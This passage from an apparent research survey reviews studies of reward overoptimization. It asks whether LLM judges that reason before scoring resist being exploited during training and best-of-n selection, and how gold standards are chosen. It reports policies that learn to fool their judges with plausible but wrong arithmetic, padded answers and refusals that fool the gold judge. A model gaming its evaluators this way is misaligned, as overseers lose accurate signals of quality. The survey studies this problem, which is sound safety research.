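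Missing traces can explain why thinking judges had no advantage, but not why they did worse than answer-only judges. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, policies exploited both the undistilled thinking judges and the answer-only judges. Something else must have helped the answer-only judges on stories or harmed the thinking ones.

To test this explanation, researchers could repeat the story experiment with a gold judge that reasons. They would train one group of thinking judges on its reasoning traces and verdicts, and another on its verdicts alone. A third group could learn from an unrelated judge's traces, using only those that reach the same verdict as the gold judge. If gold reward held up with the first group but not the second, the traces would matter. If it also held up with the third, the benefit would probably come from learning to reason well about stories rather than from copying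 the gold judge's blind spots.

### Candidate explanation: a gold judge in the same format

In each study, the more successful judges used the same format as the gold judge. Liu and colleagues used a thinking gold judge and got higher gold reward with thinking judges, while Raychev and colleagues used an answer-only gold judge and usually got higher gold reward with answer-only judges. Judges with the same format may share blind spots even when neither has copied the other's reasoning, and exploiting a shared blind spot doesn't lower gold reward.

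Raychev and colleagues suggest one way this could happen. Fine-tuning on human-written stories may have little effect on how a judge evaluates very different text, so as the policy's stories become stranger, judges may revert to the preferences of the original Qwen3 models. If those preferences depend on whether the model reasons first, the answer-only judges would drift in the same direction as the answer-only gold judge. The repeated opening line and the second judge's even split are compatible with this explanation, but neither is strong evidence for it.

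Gold reward fell with Liu and colleagues' undistilled thinking judges even though they had the same format as the gold judge, so a shared format isn't enough to keep gold reward high. Trace distillation may have made their other thinking judges similar enough to the gold judge to make the same mistakes. The effects of format and distillation are hard to separate with the existing results, because only a gold judge that reasons has traces to copy.

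The format explanation is easier to test because it requires no new policy training. Researchers could train two gold judges on the same Reddit votes, one thinking and one answer-only, and have both rate the stories the policies have already written. If each gold judge favoured the policies trained with judges of its own format, the conflict between the studies would largely come from how they measured gold reward. If both favoured the policies trained with answer-only judges, a shared format could not explain the story results. Human ratings of a sample of the same stories would show whether either gold judge was right.

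## What do training experiments that changed the judge in other ways add?

The two studies that compared thinking and answer-only judges don't separate the effect of thinking from the effect of how the judges learned to think. Three other studies from 2026 help distinguish these effects. One changed what the judge learned from, another which model did the judging, and the third the judge's size and family. None of them varied the thinking budget.

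### Learning from an expert's critiques

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, looked for ways to train a policy when an expert can grade only a small share of its answers. A cheaper proxy learns from the expert's grades, and the policy trains against the proxy. The expert then grades some of the policy's newer answers, and the proxy learns from those grades too.

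A strong language model served as the expert, and its score was the gold reward. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories and Claude Opus 4.1 graded them. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, wrote plans for AI alignment experiments and Claude Opus 4.5 graded them. The expert always wrote a critique before giving a score from 0 to 100. The proxy started from the same model as the policy, so in the story experiment Qwen3-8B, in thinking mode, graded stories by Qwen3-8B.

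To find out how much improvement was possible, Ye and Benton first trained policies directly on the expert's scores. The scores rose by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. They stopped there because further training made the policies' answers nearly identical to each other, and they measured every other method's gains as a share of these.

Policies trained against the untrained proxy improved at first, then overoptimized within a few hundred steps. At their best, they had recovered 8% of the possible gain on stories (about 3 points) and 39% on plans (about 7 points). Both proxies wrote out their reasoning before scoring, so thinking alone didn't prevent overoptimization. There was no answer-only version of the untrained proxy to compare against, so thinking may still have helped somewhat.

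Trace distillation worked much better. Ye and Benton trained the story proxy on 20,000 of the expert's full gradings, then on 10,000 new ones after every 800 steps of policy training. The policy recovered the whole gain with this method, and around 80% of it with about a seventh as many gradings.

A scalar reward model, trained for comparison on the same number of stories, received only the expert's scores. In every round, policies overoptimized against it within 200 steps, which is fewer than 13,000 stories at 64 per step. New scores from the expert made the reward model accurate again each time, but the policy exploited the updated version just as quickly.

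Ye and Benton tracked accuracy with a statistic based on *advantage*, which is how far an answer's score lies above or below the average for its prompt. If a small training step makes answers more or less probable in proportion to their proxy advantage, then

change in expert reward ≈ η × average of [expert advantage × proxy advantage],

where η is the size of the step. A positive correlation between the two advantages should therefore mean that the expert's score is about to rise. In practice, the score sometimes fell while the correlation was positive. The researchers suspect that sudden failures, such as incoherent or very long stories, cost more than the formula predicts.

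With the score-only proxy, the correlation jumped after each update, then dropped sharply within a few hundred steps. A test just after an update would not have shown this drop.

### Critiques in training, or reasoning when scoring?

The score-only proxy differed from the successful one in two ways. It never learned from a critique, and it couldn't write anything before scoring.

| Story proxy | Learned from critiques | Reasons before scoring | Result |
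|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | No | Yes | Overoptimized within a few hundred steps |
| Trained on scores only | No | No | Overoptimized within 200 steps |
| Trained on full gradings | Yes | Yes | Up to 100% of the possible gain |
| Trained on critiques, scores at once | Yes | No | Not tested |

The missing experiment in the last row would show whether reasoning is still necessary once a judge has learned from critiques. Researchers could train a judge to write its score before its critique, then stop it after the score.

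The evidence suggests that a judge's training data matters a great deal. Liu and colleagues' thinking judges failed without trace distillation, even though they reasoned before every verdict. Ye and Benton found something similar when they trained a new policy from scratch against the proxy from each round of trace distillation. The proxies all reasoned the same way and agreed with the expert about equally well on the starting policy's stories, but only those from the second and third rounds led to the full gain. The first-round proxy, unlike the later ones, had never learned from a partly optimized policy's stories. The later proxies had also seen more gradings in total, so the benefit may not come only from those stories.

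Two studies of judges on fixed test sets are relevant to the same question. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) compares judges that all reason before giving a verdict, and those rewarded for both sound reasons and correct verdicts did better than those rewarded for correct verdicts alone. This supports the view that training matters. In *Through the Judge's Eyes* (2025), a judge trained only on ratings did worse than one that also learned from reasoning traces. The paper attributes the gap to the first judge's lack of reasoning when scoring, but the two judges also had different training data, as Ye and Benton's did.

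The proxy can learn from the expert without copying its wording. In another version, Ye and Benton showed the proxy the expert's critique, had it write its own grading, and then trained it to produce such gradings without seeing the critique. This recovered about 80% of the gain, the same as direct imitation with a similar amount of data. It worked equally well when the proxy saw the critique without the expert's score.

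Putting the expert's gradings in the proxy's prompt was much less effective. Policies overoptimized faster when the prompt contained five full gradings as examples than when it contained a marking guide based on the expert's gradings. The marking guide recovered at most 35% of the gain on stories.

The copying problem from Liu and colleagues' study applies here too, because the same expert wrote the critiques and supplied the gold reward. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, but the gap between the score-only and full-grading proxies was large compared with the variation between runs.

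### A stronger judge for medicine and science

Mahmoud and colleagues kept the training method the same and changed the judge. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o mini or gpt-oss-120b to check the criteria. The panel of three frontier models supplied the gold reward. On the starting policy's answers, GPT-4o mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria, while gpt-oss-120b agreed on 92.1% in both subjects.

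Every 25 steps, the researchers measured what share of the policy's credit for newly credited criteria was wrong. They counted credit as wrong if all three panel models rejected it. For example, if a policy gains credit for ten equally weighted criteria and all three models reject the credit for four of them, the share is 40%.

| Training judge | Wrong share of new credit, medicine | Wrong share of new credit, science |
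|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with GPT-4o mini, most of the policy's new credit was for things the panel couldn't find in its answers. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise of about 25 points in medicine.

The stronger judge also gave better results on HealthBench, with a later and higher peak. The run in the introduction that peaked at 0.293 at step 200 used GPT-4o mini. The run with the stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still at 0.316 at step 450. There was only one run with each judge, and the comparison is by training step.

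Some of the stronger judge's remaining errors may actually be errors by the panel. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how well each model matched medical experts' pass or fail decisions, using macro-F1, which weights passes and fails equally. gpt-oss-120b scored 80.2, the three panel models scored between 79.7 and 80.9, and GPT-4o mini scored 76.3.

The two judges made the same kinds of mistake, but GPT-4o mini made about seven times as many. In 36% of the mistakes, the judge gave credit for a criterion with several parts when the answer met only some of them. For example, if a criterion for the egg question required both the boiling time and the reason the yolk stays soft, the judge would accept the time alone. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer hadn't said, and in 29% it accepted a claim that was related to the right one but less specific or different. More careful checking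 could plausibly catch errors like these.

However, this experiment can't show whether more thinking would help. Both judges were instructed to write an explanation before each verdict, so even GPT-4o mini was a thinking judge in the broad sense, and policies still exploited it heavily. gpt-oss-120b also reasons before explaining, but it is more capable in other ways too. Training policies against gpt-oss-120b at different reasoning settings, without retraining it, would isolate the effect of thinking.

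### Careful marking with an incomplete list

The answers still got worse overall with the stronger judge. The medical run in the introduction, in which answers grew longer and factual correctness fell, used gpt-oss-120b as the judge. The panel models preferred the final policy to the original model on 85.8% of prompts when they compared answers using the criteria, but they preferred the original model on 78.4% when they compared answers without the criteria.

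About 90% of the criteria's total weight rewarded answers for including things such as particular facts, safety warnings or a clear style, and only about 9% rewarded them for avoiding errors or unwanted material. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Longer answers met more criteria but also tended to contain more false claims.

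An answer can meet every criterion on the list and still include a false claim that none of them covers. Thinking harder about each criterion can't solve this problem. The judge would have to look for errors the list doesn't cover, and its instructions would have to let it lower the score for them.

Quality still fell less with the better judge, gpt-oss-120b. In ratings made without the criteria, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.3 points out of 7 under GPT-4o mini and by about 1 point under gpt-oss-120b. In science, it fell by 1.7 and 0.3 points. Whether the gpt-oss-120b runs count as overoptimized depends on the gold standard, because the gold reward based on the criteria kept pace with the proxy, but without the criteria the panel rated the final policy below the starting model.

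### Twelve pairings without any reasoning

Wang tested whether the judge itself or the gap in ability between judge and policy determines how fast a policy learns to fool its judge. The experiments paired two Qwen2.5 policies (0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters) with eight judges (0.6 to 8 billion) in twelve combinations. The policies solved school arithmetic problems from GSM8K. The judge was given the problem and the solution, but no reference answer, and assessed whether the final answer was correct. The reward came from the probabilities the judge assigned to "Yes" and "No", so none of the judges reasoned before answering.

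Before training, Wang set a threshold for each pairing so that the judge accepted 80% of the policy's correct solutions. The *false-positive rate*, F, is the share of wrong solutions that score above this threshold. If F₀ is the rate at the start, the *fooled fraction* is

h = (F − F₀) / (1 − F₀).

The measure h is 0 if the judge is no easier to fool than before training and 1 if it accepts every wrong solution. For example, the Qwen2.5 judge with 7 billion parameters accepted 16% of the smaller policy's wrong solutions at first and 47% later, which gives h = 0.37.

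*Onset* measures how quickly the policy learns to fool the judge. It is the first step at which h reaches 0.5 and stays there for two consecutive five-step windows. Wang also used a threshold of 0.3. The *plateau* is the average of h over steps 101 to 150 and measures how thoroughly the policy fools the judge.

Before training, Wang measured each judge's AUC, the probability that the judge scores a random correct solution above a random wrong one. A judge that guesses has an AUC of 0.5. The table shows the results for the smaller policy.

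| Judge | AUC | Onset, in steps | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.740 | 19 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.844 | 26 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.885 | about 192 | 0.37 |
| Llama, 3B | 0.762 | 39 | 0.83 |
| Llama, 8B | 0.842 | 44 | 0.67 |
| OLMo-2, 1B | 0.759 | 19 | 0.99 |
| OLMo-2, 7B | 0.829 | 25 | 0.85 |

Policies tended to fool the more discriminating judges less thoroughly. Across all twelve pairings, the rank correlation between AUC and the plateau was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). There is weaker evidence that policies also took longer to fool these judges. The correlation between AUC and onset at the lower threshold was 0.51, but the interval included zero (−0.18 to 0.92). Several pairings shared a judge or a policy, so these intervals understate the uncertainty.

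Within each family, the larger judge had a lower plateau, in line with Gao and colleagues' results for larger scalar reward models. But size doesn't explain the differences between families. Among the largest judges, the plateau was 0.37 for Qwen2.5, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo-2, and the Llama and OLMo-2 judges had almost the same AUC.

These experiments don't show the usual rise and fall of gold reward. When the policy always chose its most probable next token, its average accuracy rose by at most about 4 percentage points in any pairing. Under the smallest OLMo-2 judge, accuracy fell from 33% to 2%. Because accuracy barely peaked, a later onset can't be read as later overoptimization.

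Wang also trained both policies with correctness itself as the reward. The larger policy's accuracy then rose by 5.4 points, so the judges were the reason it had not progressed when trained on their rewards. The smaller policy made no clear progress even with this perfect reward, perhaps because training was too short.

The usual curve does appear in mathematics with more capable models. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash policy on competition-style problems with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the reward kept rising. Averaging eight verdicts per solution to compute the reward didn't prevent this overoptimization. The policy exploited an even weaker judge sooner.

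When the researchers trained the policy to criticize solutions as well as write them, and showed the judge a critique of up to 150 words, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and held up for much longer. The judge benefited from extra text that it hadn't written itself. Learning was also slower, because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter and used only half of each batch to train the solver. This could explain part of the delay when measured in training steps.

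### Would reasoning have caught the mistakes?

The wrong solutions that fooled Wang's judges were fluent and contained ordinary mistakes. In one, the policy correctly calculated that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge accepted it. Of 220 such answers, 127 used a wrong method and 54 contained an arithmetic slip. A judge that worked through the problem should catch many of these.

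*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) used the same collection of problems and found that the way a judge checks answers can greatly change how many wrong ones it accepts. Qwen3 models learned from their own judgments of their own solutions, until the judge accepted 94% of solutions when only 20% were right. When told to recompute the answer, the judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong ones. When it had to commit to its own answer before using the policy's, it accepted only 1.2% of wrong ones, even though it could see the policy's answer throughout. Policies trained with this version of the judge as the reward never learned to fool it.

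Zhou explains that if a judge solves the problem independently and accepts only matching answers, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate, which was about 7% here. The actual false-positive rate was 71.9%, so the judge's recomputed answers weren't independent of the answers it was checking. A larger thinking budget might not help such a judge much if it spends the extra tokens following the policy's argument.

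This fix needs an answer the judge can match, so it wouldn't work directly for stories or open-ended advice. Zhou also restricted the policies' reasoning to keep their accuracy low, which left more wrong answers to exploit. When the policies could reason step by step, the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and true accuracy was much smaller.

### Judge quality compared with thinking

The three main studies give stronger evidence that a better judge helps than that thinking does. None of Wang's judges reasoned, yet they ranged from fairly robust to almost completely fooled. Policies still exploited Ye and Benton's untrained proxies and GPT-4o mini, although these wrote out reasons before their verdicts. Thinking may still delay overoptimization by making a judge more accurate on the answers a policy writes during training. But using a more capable model as the judge or training it on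 newer answers can do that too, so a comparison of thinking budgets has to hold both constant.

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, agreement with the gold judge barely predicted which judges would resist overoptimization, probably because those judges differed less in quality. Most of their fine-tuned judges were within a few points of each other, while GPT-4o mini and gpt-oss-120b were 9 points apart in medicine and 16 in science. This explanation fits Wen and colleagues' results for scalar reward models.

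The type of error a judge makes matters as well as the number. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes an experiment in which a 4-billion-parameter policy trained against deliberately flawed checkers while an exact checker scored every answer. Training with one overly lenient checker lowered the true reward in every repeat, compared with training on the exact reward, and the policy exploited a second lenient checker even more. Wrongly accepting bad answers gives the policy something to exploit, while wrongly rejecting good ones wastes some of the training signal. The most useful test of extra thinking would therefore measure whether the judge wrongly accepts fewer answers from a policy that is already optimizing against it.

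## Do thinking evaluators hold up better when they pick the best of many answers?

Looking for the point where gold reward peaks takes less compute with best-of-n than with training, because the policy's weights stay fixed. In mathematics and code, a program can also supply the gold reward. In the main best-of-n experiments, evaluators that reason at length usually pick better answers than evaluators that don't. It is still unclear whether using them also delays the peak, mostly because published tests stop too early or combine best-of-n with voting.

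### One pool of answers gives every curve

The researcher samples a pool of N answers to each prompt and checks them all against the gold standard. The evaluator then scores the whole pool at each thinking budget, and the rest is arithmetic. If best-of-n runs on a random subset of n answers, it returns the answer with the i-th lowest score in the pool with probability

C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n),

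where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The other n − 1 answers in the subset must all come from the i − 1 answers that score lower. Weighting each answer's gold reward by this probability gives the expected gold reward at n.

Suppose a pool has four answers and only one is correct. With a small thinking budget, the evaluator ranks the correct answer second, below a wrong one. Accuracy then rises from 25% at n = 1 to 33% at n = 2, before falling to 25% at n = 3 and zero at n = 4. With a larger budget, the evaluator ranks the correct answer first, and accuracy is 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% for n = 1 to 4. Both curves use the same four answers, so luck in sampling can't explain the difference between them.

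The right-hand end of each curve is the least reliable part, because when n = N the only possible subset for each prompt is the whole pool. A thinking evaluator's scores also depend on the traces it samples, so scoring the pool only once leaves some random variation that averaging over more subsets can't remove.

### Good results, but only up to eight answers

In *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators*, Kim, Wu and colleagues (2025) had three language models write 64 answers to each problem in seven collections of maths, science and coding problems. They compared ten direct evaluators, which write nothing before scoring, with four that write a short critique first. They also tested two models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length but not specifically to evaluate answers.

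A single answer was correct 38.2% of the time on average. The table shows accuracy, in percent, for some of the evaluators.

| Evaluator | n = 8 | n = 64 | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, RLHFlow 8B (Mistral version) | 39.4 | 35.5 | 40.2 at n = 2 |
| Direct, Skywork 8B | 44.6 | 44.8 | 45.5 at n = 16 |
| Direct, Qwen2.5-Math 72B | 48.2 | 50.6 | 50.6 at n = 64 |
| Short critique, Prometheus 7B | 41.7 | 39.7 | 41.7 at n = 8 |
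| Short critique, Qwen2.5 72B | 45.9 | 45.6 | 45.9 at n = 8 |
| Long reasoning, 7B | 48.7 | Not tested | 48.7 at n = 8 |
| Long reasoning, 32B | 51.1 | Not tested | 51.1 at n = 8 |

The larger reasoning model did better when choosing from eight answers than any direct evaluator did when choosing from 64. The researchers stopped the reasoning models at eight answers to keep the total computing power comparable, so this is a strong result for a developer with a fixed amount of computing power.

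They also conclude that reasoning evaluators suffer less from overoptimization, but the curves for those evaluators stop at n = 8, which makes them weak evidence. Twelve of the other fourteen evaluators were also still improving between four and eight answers, and eight of those twelve had dropped below their best by n = 64. The reasoning models might have done the same. If an evaluator is wrong only about the 1% of answers it scores highest, a sample of eight answers will include at least one of them 8% of the time, while a sample of 64 will include one 47% of the time.

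A little reasoning didn't prevent a decline. All four evaluators that wrote short critiques did best at n = 8, although they had lost only 0.3 to 2 points by n = 64.

The study also varied how much the reasoning models wrote. The 32-billion-parameter model reached 51.1% with one trace per answer and 50.3% with a separate trace for each step (about ten per answer). Averaging the two kinds of score gave 52.0%. A single trace that had to judge every step gave 48.1%, so what the evaluator had to check seems to matter at least as much as how much it wrote. These gaps are small, and they all come from tests with eight answers or fewer.

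### Adding reasoning to the same model

*Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) made a fairer comparison by fine-tuning the same Google Gemma models as scalar reward models, answer-only judges and thinking judges. The judges answered "Yes" or "No", and the score they gave was the probability of "Yes".

The researchers trained the evaluators on school arithmetic, then tested them on harder competition problems. The reasoning evaluator needed about five answers per problem to match the scalar model's accuracy with 32. On college mathematics, the scalar model reached 53.0% accuracy when choosing from 32 answers, and the reasoning evaluator reached 56.1%. The answer-only judge did about as well as the scalar model or slightly better, so most of the improvement came with the reasoning.

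One of their examples shows the kind of mistake that reasoning can catch. In a math problem, two streaming services cost $10 each, with 20% off for buying both, and one solution gave the price of the pair as $8 instead of $16. The scalar model scored this solution 0.999 out of 1, while the reasoning evaluator scored it 0.0015. Best-of-n would very likely return the wrong solution if it used the scalar model, but almost never if it used the reasoning evaluator.

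Zhang and colleagues varied the budget by averaging the scores from 1 to 32 traces per answer. Accuracy on school arithmetic rose with the number of traces for all three model sizes, and they report no decline as the number of answers grew. But the reasoning evaluators had also learned from explanations that another model wrote with access to a correct solution. Some of the benefit may come from this extra supervision, as with trace distillation in the training experiments.

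Shi and Jin (2025) used many more answers per problem in *Heimdall*. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model to check solutions with long reasoning, then collected 256 solutions to each of 30 problems from AIME 2025, an American mathematics contest, and 64 verdicts on each solution. They could then compute accuracy for any combination of up to 256 solutions per problem and 64 verdicts per solution.

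The budget here is the number of verdicts, not their length. The best method grouped solutions by their final answer, averaged the verdicts for each group and penalized answers that few solutions had reached, so it wasn't ordinary best-of-n. Accuracy rose from 54.2% with a single solution to 83.3% with the full pool, while a majority vote without checking levelled off at 70%. More solutions and more verdicts both helped throughout.

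Ordinary best-of-n, which ranked each solution by its own average verdict, fell further behind the grouping method when there were many solutions. Grouping counts correct solutions together, so one overrated solution does less damage. But it requires answers that match exactly, so it doesn't work for tasks like essay writing.

Shi and Jin found that repeated verdicts eventually stopped helping too, with the accuracy of a majority verdict levelling off at about 96% on these problems. They attribute the remaining mistakes to biases that more verdicts can't remove. In the same study, accuracy on the previous year's contest rose from 62.5% to 94.5% during training as the model's reasoning grew longer. Training changed the model as well as the length of its reasoning, so the rise doesn't measure the effect of length alone.

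*Calibrated Reasoning* (2025) tests a thinking evaluator that requests another answer only after rejecting the first two. This method beat majority voting when the limit on answers was low and roughly matched it when the limit was high. None of these studies reports a peak for the same evaluator at several thinking budgets. Kim, Wu and colleagues had 64 answers to every problem but scored only eight of them, so they could have extended their curves just by scoring the rest.

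### Why accuracy levels off or falls

An evaluator that sometimes accepts wrong answers can limit accuracy however many samples it sees. Suppose it only accepts or rejects, and best-of-n picks at random among the accepted answers. If a share p of answers is correct, and the evaluator accepts a share t of correct answers and f of wrong ones, accuracy on that problem approaches

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

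as n grows. With p = 10%, t = 95% and f = 5%, the limit is 68%. Reducing f to 1% raises it to 91%. If half of the answers are correct, the limit is already 95% at f = 5%, so an evaluator that thinks harder has most to offer on problems the policy rarely solves.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) describe the same limit for code that has to pass an incomplete set of tests. More attempts don't make the tests stricter. They find that when wrong programs that pass are penalized, the best number of attempts is often below ten.

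Accuracy on a single problem can fall only if the highest-scoring answers are worse than the ones just below them. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) found that their scalar evaluator with 6 billion parameters chose better solutions as n rose to 400 and worse ones after that. They attributed the decline to wrong solutions that happened to score highly.

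In *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested a scalar evaluator with 1.5 billion parameters on up to 128 answers per problem and found that accuracy flattened and then fell as the number of answers grew. With 32 answers to each AIME 2025 problem, picking the evaluator's top-scored answer (best-of-n) gave 60.8% accuracy, compared with 66.6% for a simple majority vote and 68.8% for a vote weighted by the evaluator's scores. *One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation* (2026) reports a similar pattern with another fast evaluator. With 128 answers, best-of-n was on average more than 10 percentage points less accurate than a weighted vote.

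Montgomery and colleagues also compared their small evaluator with Heimdall, the model from Shi and Jin's study, on equal computing power. The small evaluator with voting did better at every pool size up to 128 when Heimdall gave one verdict per solution. Heimdall needed nearly 76 times as much computation to check 32 solutions, and a developer could use that computation to generate more solutions instead. But the two evaluators differ greatly in size, and both methods grouped answers, so the comparison shows which makes better use of computing power, not how well either resists overoptimization. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) also favours extra solutions. It finds that, for the best use of computing power, the number of solutions should grow 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the number of verdicts on each.

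### The shape of the curve

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, explain when best-of-n produces a peak at all. They replace each proxy score with its percentile u, from 0 for the lowest-scoring answers to 1 for the highest. If r(u) is the average gold reward at that percentile, the expected gold reward from best-of-n is

∫₀¹ r(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du.

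As n grows, the factor n uⁿ⁻¹ puts more weight on percentiles near 1. If r(u) rises all the way to u = 1, more samples always help. If it rises and then drops near u = 1, gold reward peaks and then declines as n grows, which is the usual pattern. If r(u) falls throughout, any selection lowers gold reward. Gold reward can also fall at first and then recover, when the evaluator is wrong about most answers but right about the very best.

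In their main experiment, Khalaf and colleagues scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts with small scalar reward models. With some of these models, the gold score rose and then fell as they picked from more answers. Other models' scores differed so much from the gold model's that not selecting at all worked best. They didn't test thinking evaluators.

They also state a theorem that the curve can turn at most once for any bounded gold reward. This holds when r(u) itself turns at most once, but not in general. For example, suppose answers are correct only if they lie between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.01%. Accuracy is then 40% at n = 1, 60% at n = 3, 1% at n = 50 and 63% at n = 10,000, so the curve turns twice. Without the condition on r(u), a fall in accuracy might be temporary, and an early rise doesn't rule out a later fall.

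Choosing among the n answers at random, with better odds for higher scores, can do less damage than always taking the top one. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) find in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* that this helps most when the proxy is poor.

### Good average scores, poor choices

Best-of-n compares only answers to the same prompt, so an evaluator can agree well with the gold standard across all prompts and still choose badly. If every model answers some prompts well and others badly, much of that agreement can come from telling easy prompts from hard ones.

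Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, compared an LLM judge's scores with reference scores on 5,000 prompts with four answers each. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-5, scored every answer from 0 to 100. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores across all answers, but at only 0.27 after subtracting each prompt's average. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference scores.

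The judge picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice. Its choices achieved 21.0% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have brought.

Ties were a large part of the problem. The judge used only about 20 different scores, and 67% of pairs of answers to the same prompt tied. Landesberg gives an example in which four answers have true values of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives them all the same score, best-of-4 picks at random and gets 0.74 on average, even if that score fairly describes the group.

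Asking the judge to compare two answers directly recovered much of the lost information. On 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and the share of the possible improvement that the judge achieved rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. About 500 easy pairs improved these results, and direct comparison didn't always help in stricter tests with four answers. Direct comparison changed the form of the verdict rather than the amount of reasoning.

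In a test of thinking budgets, a change in overall correlation may not show whether best-of-n improved. Extra thinking could help a judge recognize hard prompts, which would raise its overall correlation without improving its choices between answers to the same prompt. It could also separate answers that used to tie, which would improve best-of-n even if overall correlation barely moved. The same applies to reinforcement learning methods that reward an answer for scoring higher than other answers to the same prompt.

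### Answers that sampling rarely finds

Best-of-n can only return an answer the original policy wrote, but, as Wahi points out, training can make an answer common even if the original policy would almost never have written it. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, training led the policy to routinely write a kind of refusal that fooled the gold judge. If the original policy had a one-in-a-million chance of writing such a refusal, a pool of 256 samples would contain one about 0.03% of the time.

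The KL distances differ just as much. Choosing the best of 8 answers moves the output distribution by at most 1.2 nats, and choosing the best of 256 by at most 4.5. Making a one-in-a-million answer nearly certain takes about 13.8 nats, and best-of-n would need more than a million samples per prompt to reach that distance.

A best-of-n test is therefore more useful for rejecting evaluators than for approving them. If a thinking evaluator already picks worse answers at n = 64 than at smaller n, its mistakes show up in ordinary samples, and training a policy against it will probably exploit them too. If its choices are still improving at n = 256, it may still fail on answers that nobody has sampled.

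## What can serve as the gold standard?

An experiment can detect overoptimization only if the loss of quality lowers the gold reward. In mathematics, a program can compare each answer with a known solution. For stories or medical advice, the gold reward usually comes from another language model. If that model makes the same mistakes as the training judge, the choice of gold standard can determine the result.

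### How a shared weakness can look like robustness

Suppose each judge's score is the true quality Q plus some errors. The two judges share one error, S, and each has another of its own:

proxy = Q + S + E

gold = Q + S + F

A policy can raise its proxy reward by improving Q or by exploiting S or E. Suppose a policy trained with an answer-only judge exploits E, raising it by 5 while Q falls by 2. The gold reward falls by 2, so the researchers record overoptimization.

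Now suppose thinking removes E. The next policy exploits S instead. S rises by 5 and quality again falls by 2, so the gold reward rises by 3. Thinking seems to have prevented overoptimization, although both policies got worse by the same amount.

Something like this happened when Liu and colleagues' policies learned to write refusals that fooled the gold judge. The refusals also fooled GPT-4.1, but OpenAI made both judges, so this is weak evidence that they would fool judges from other developers. Liu and colleagues used a benchmark that also offers Gemini 2.5 as a judge, but they chose GPT-4.1 because its versions are easier to track.

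Taking the gold judge and the training judge from different model families doesn't guarantee that they are independent. Liu and colleagues did this, but trace distillation may still have passed the gold judge's weaknesses to the training judge.

Raychev and colleagues used Qwen3 models for the policies, the training judges, the gold judge and the second judge that checked the gold ratings. Both the gold judge and the second judge gave their verdicts without reasoning.

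Raychev and colleagues propose a test for one kind of shared preference. It compares the gold judge's verdicts with those of the original Qwen3-32B, before fine-tuning, on human-written stories and on stories from early and late in policy training. If the two agree more as the stories get stranger, that would support the idea that fine-tuned judges revert to the original model's preferences. The test needs only new verdicts on existing stories, but it can't show whether the stories got worse.

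### Comparing the options

| Gold standard | Cost | Exactness | Independence from the proxy | Closeness to what people want |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger judge | Low | Its error may grow during training | Low if it shares a family, format or training data | Depends on its instructions |
| Panel of judges from different families | Several times one judge | Same problem, less dependent on one model | Better, but members can share mistakes | Depends on their instructions |
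| Human raters | A dollar or more per comparison | Noisy | High | Highest |
| Program | Very low | Exact for what it checks | Complete | Covers only part of quality |
| Judge with a planted bias | Two judges per answer | Exact only about the planted flaw | Low for the judge's other flaws | As close as the unbiased judge |

A larger judge can score enough answers to plot a whole curve, but its accuracy before training does not reliably predict its accuracy afterwards. Raychev and colleagues tested their gold judge on 1,000 pairs of human-written stories. They also used these pairs, with new labels, to test the training judges and took the prompts for evaluating the policies from them, so the three checks were not independent.

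A panel reduces the influence of any one model's quirks. Each of the three models on Mahmoud and colleagues' panel agreed with the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria, but combining their verdicts didn't improve agreement with medical experts. Requiring all three to reject a criterion gave a macro-F1 of 80.5, within the range of the individual models. The experts had graded answers by older GPT-4 models, so this score doesn't measure how well the panel grades answers from a heavily optimized policy.

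A panel's instructions matter too, since Mahmoud and colleagues' panel reversed its overall preference when it judged without the list of criteria.

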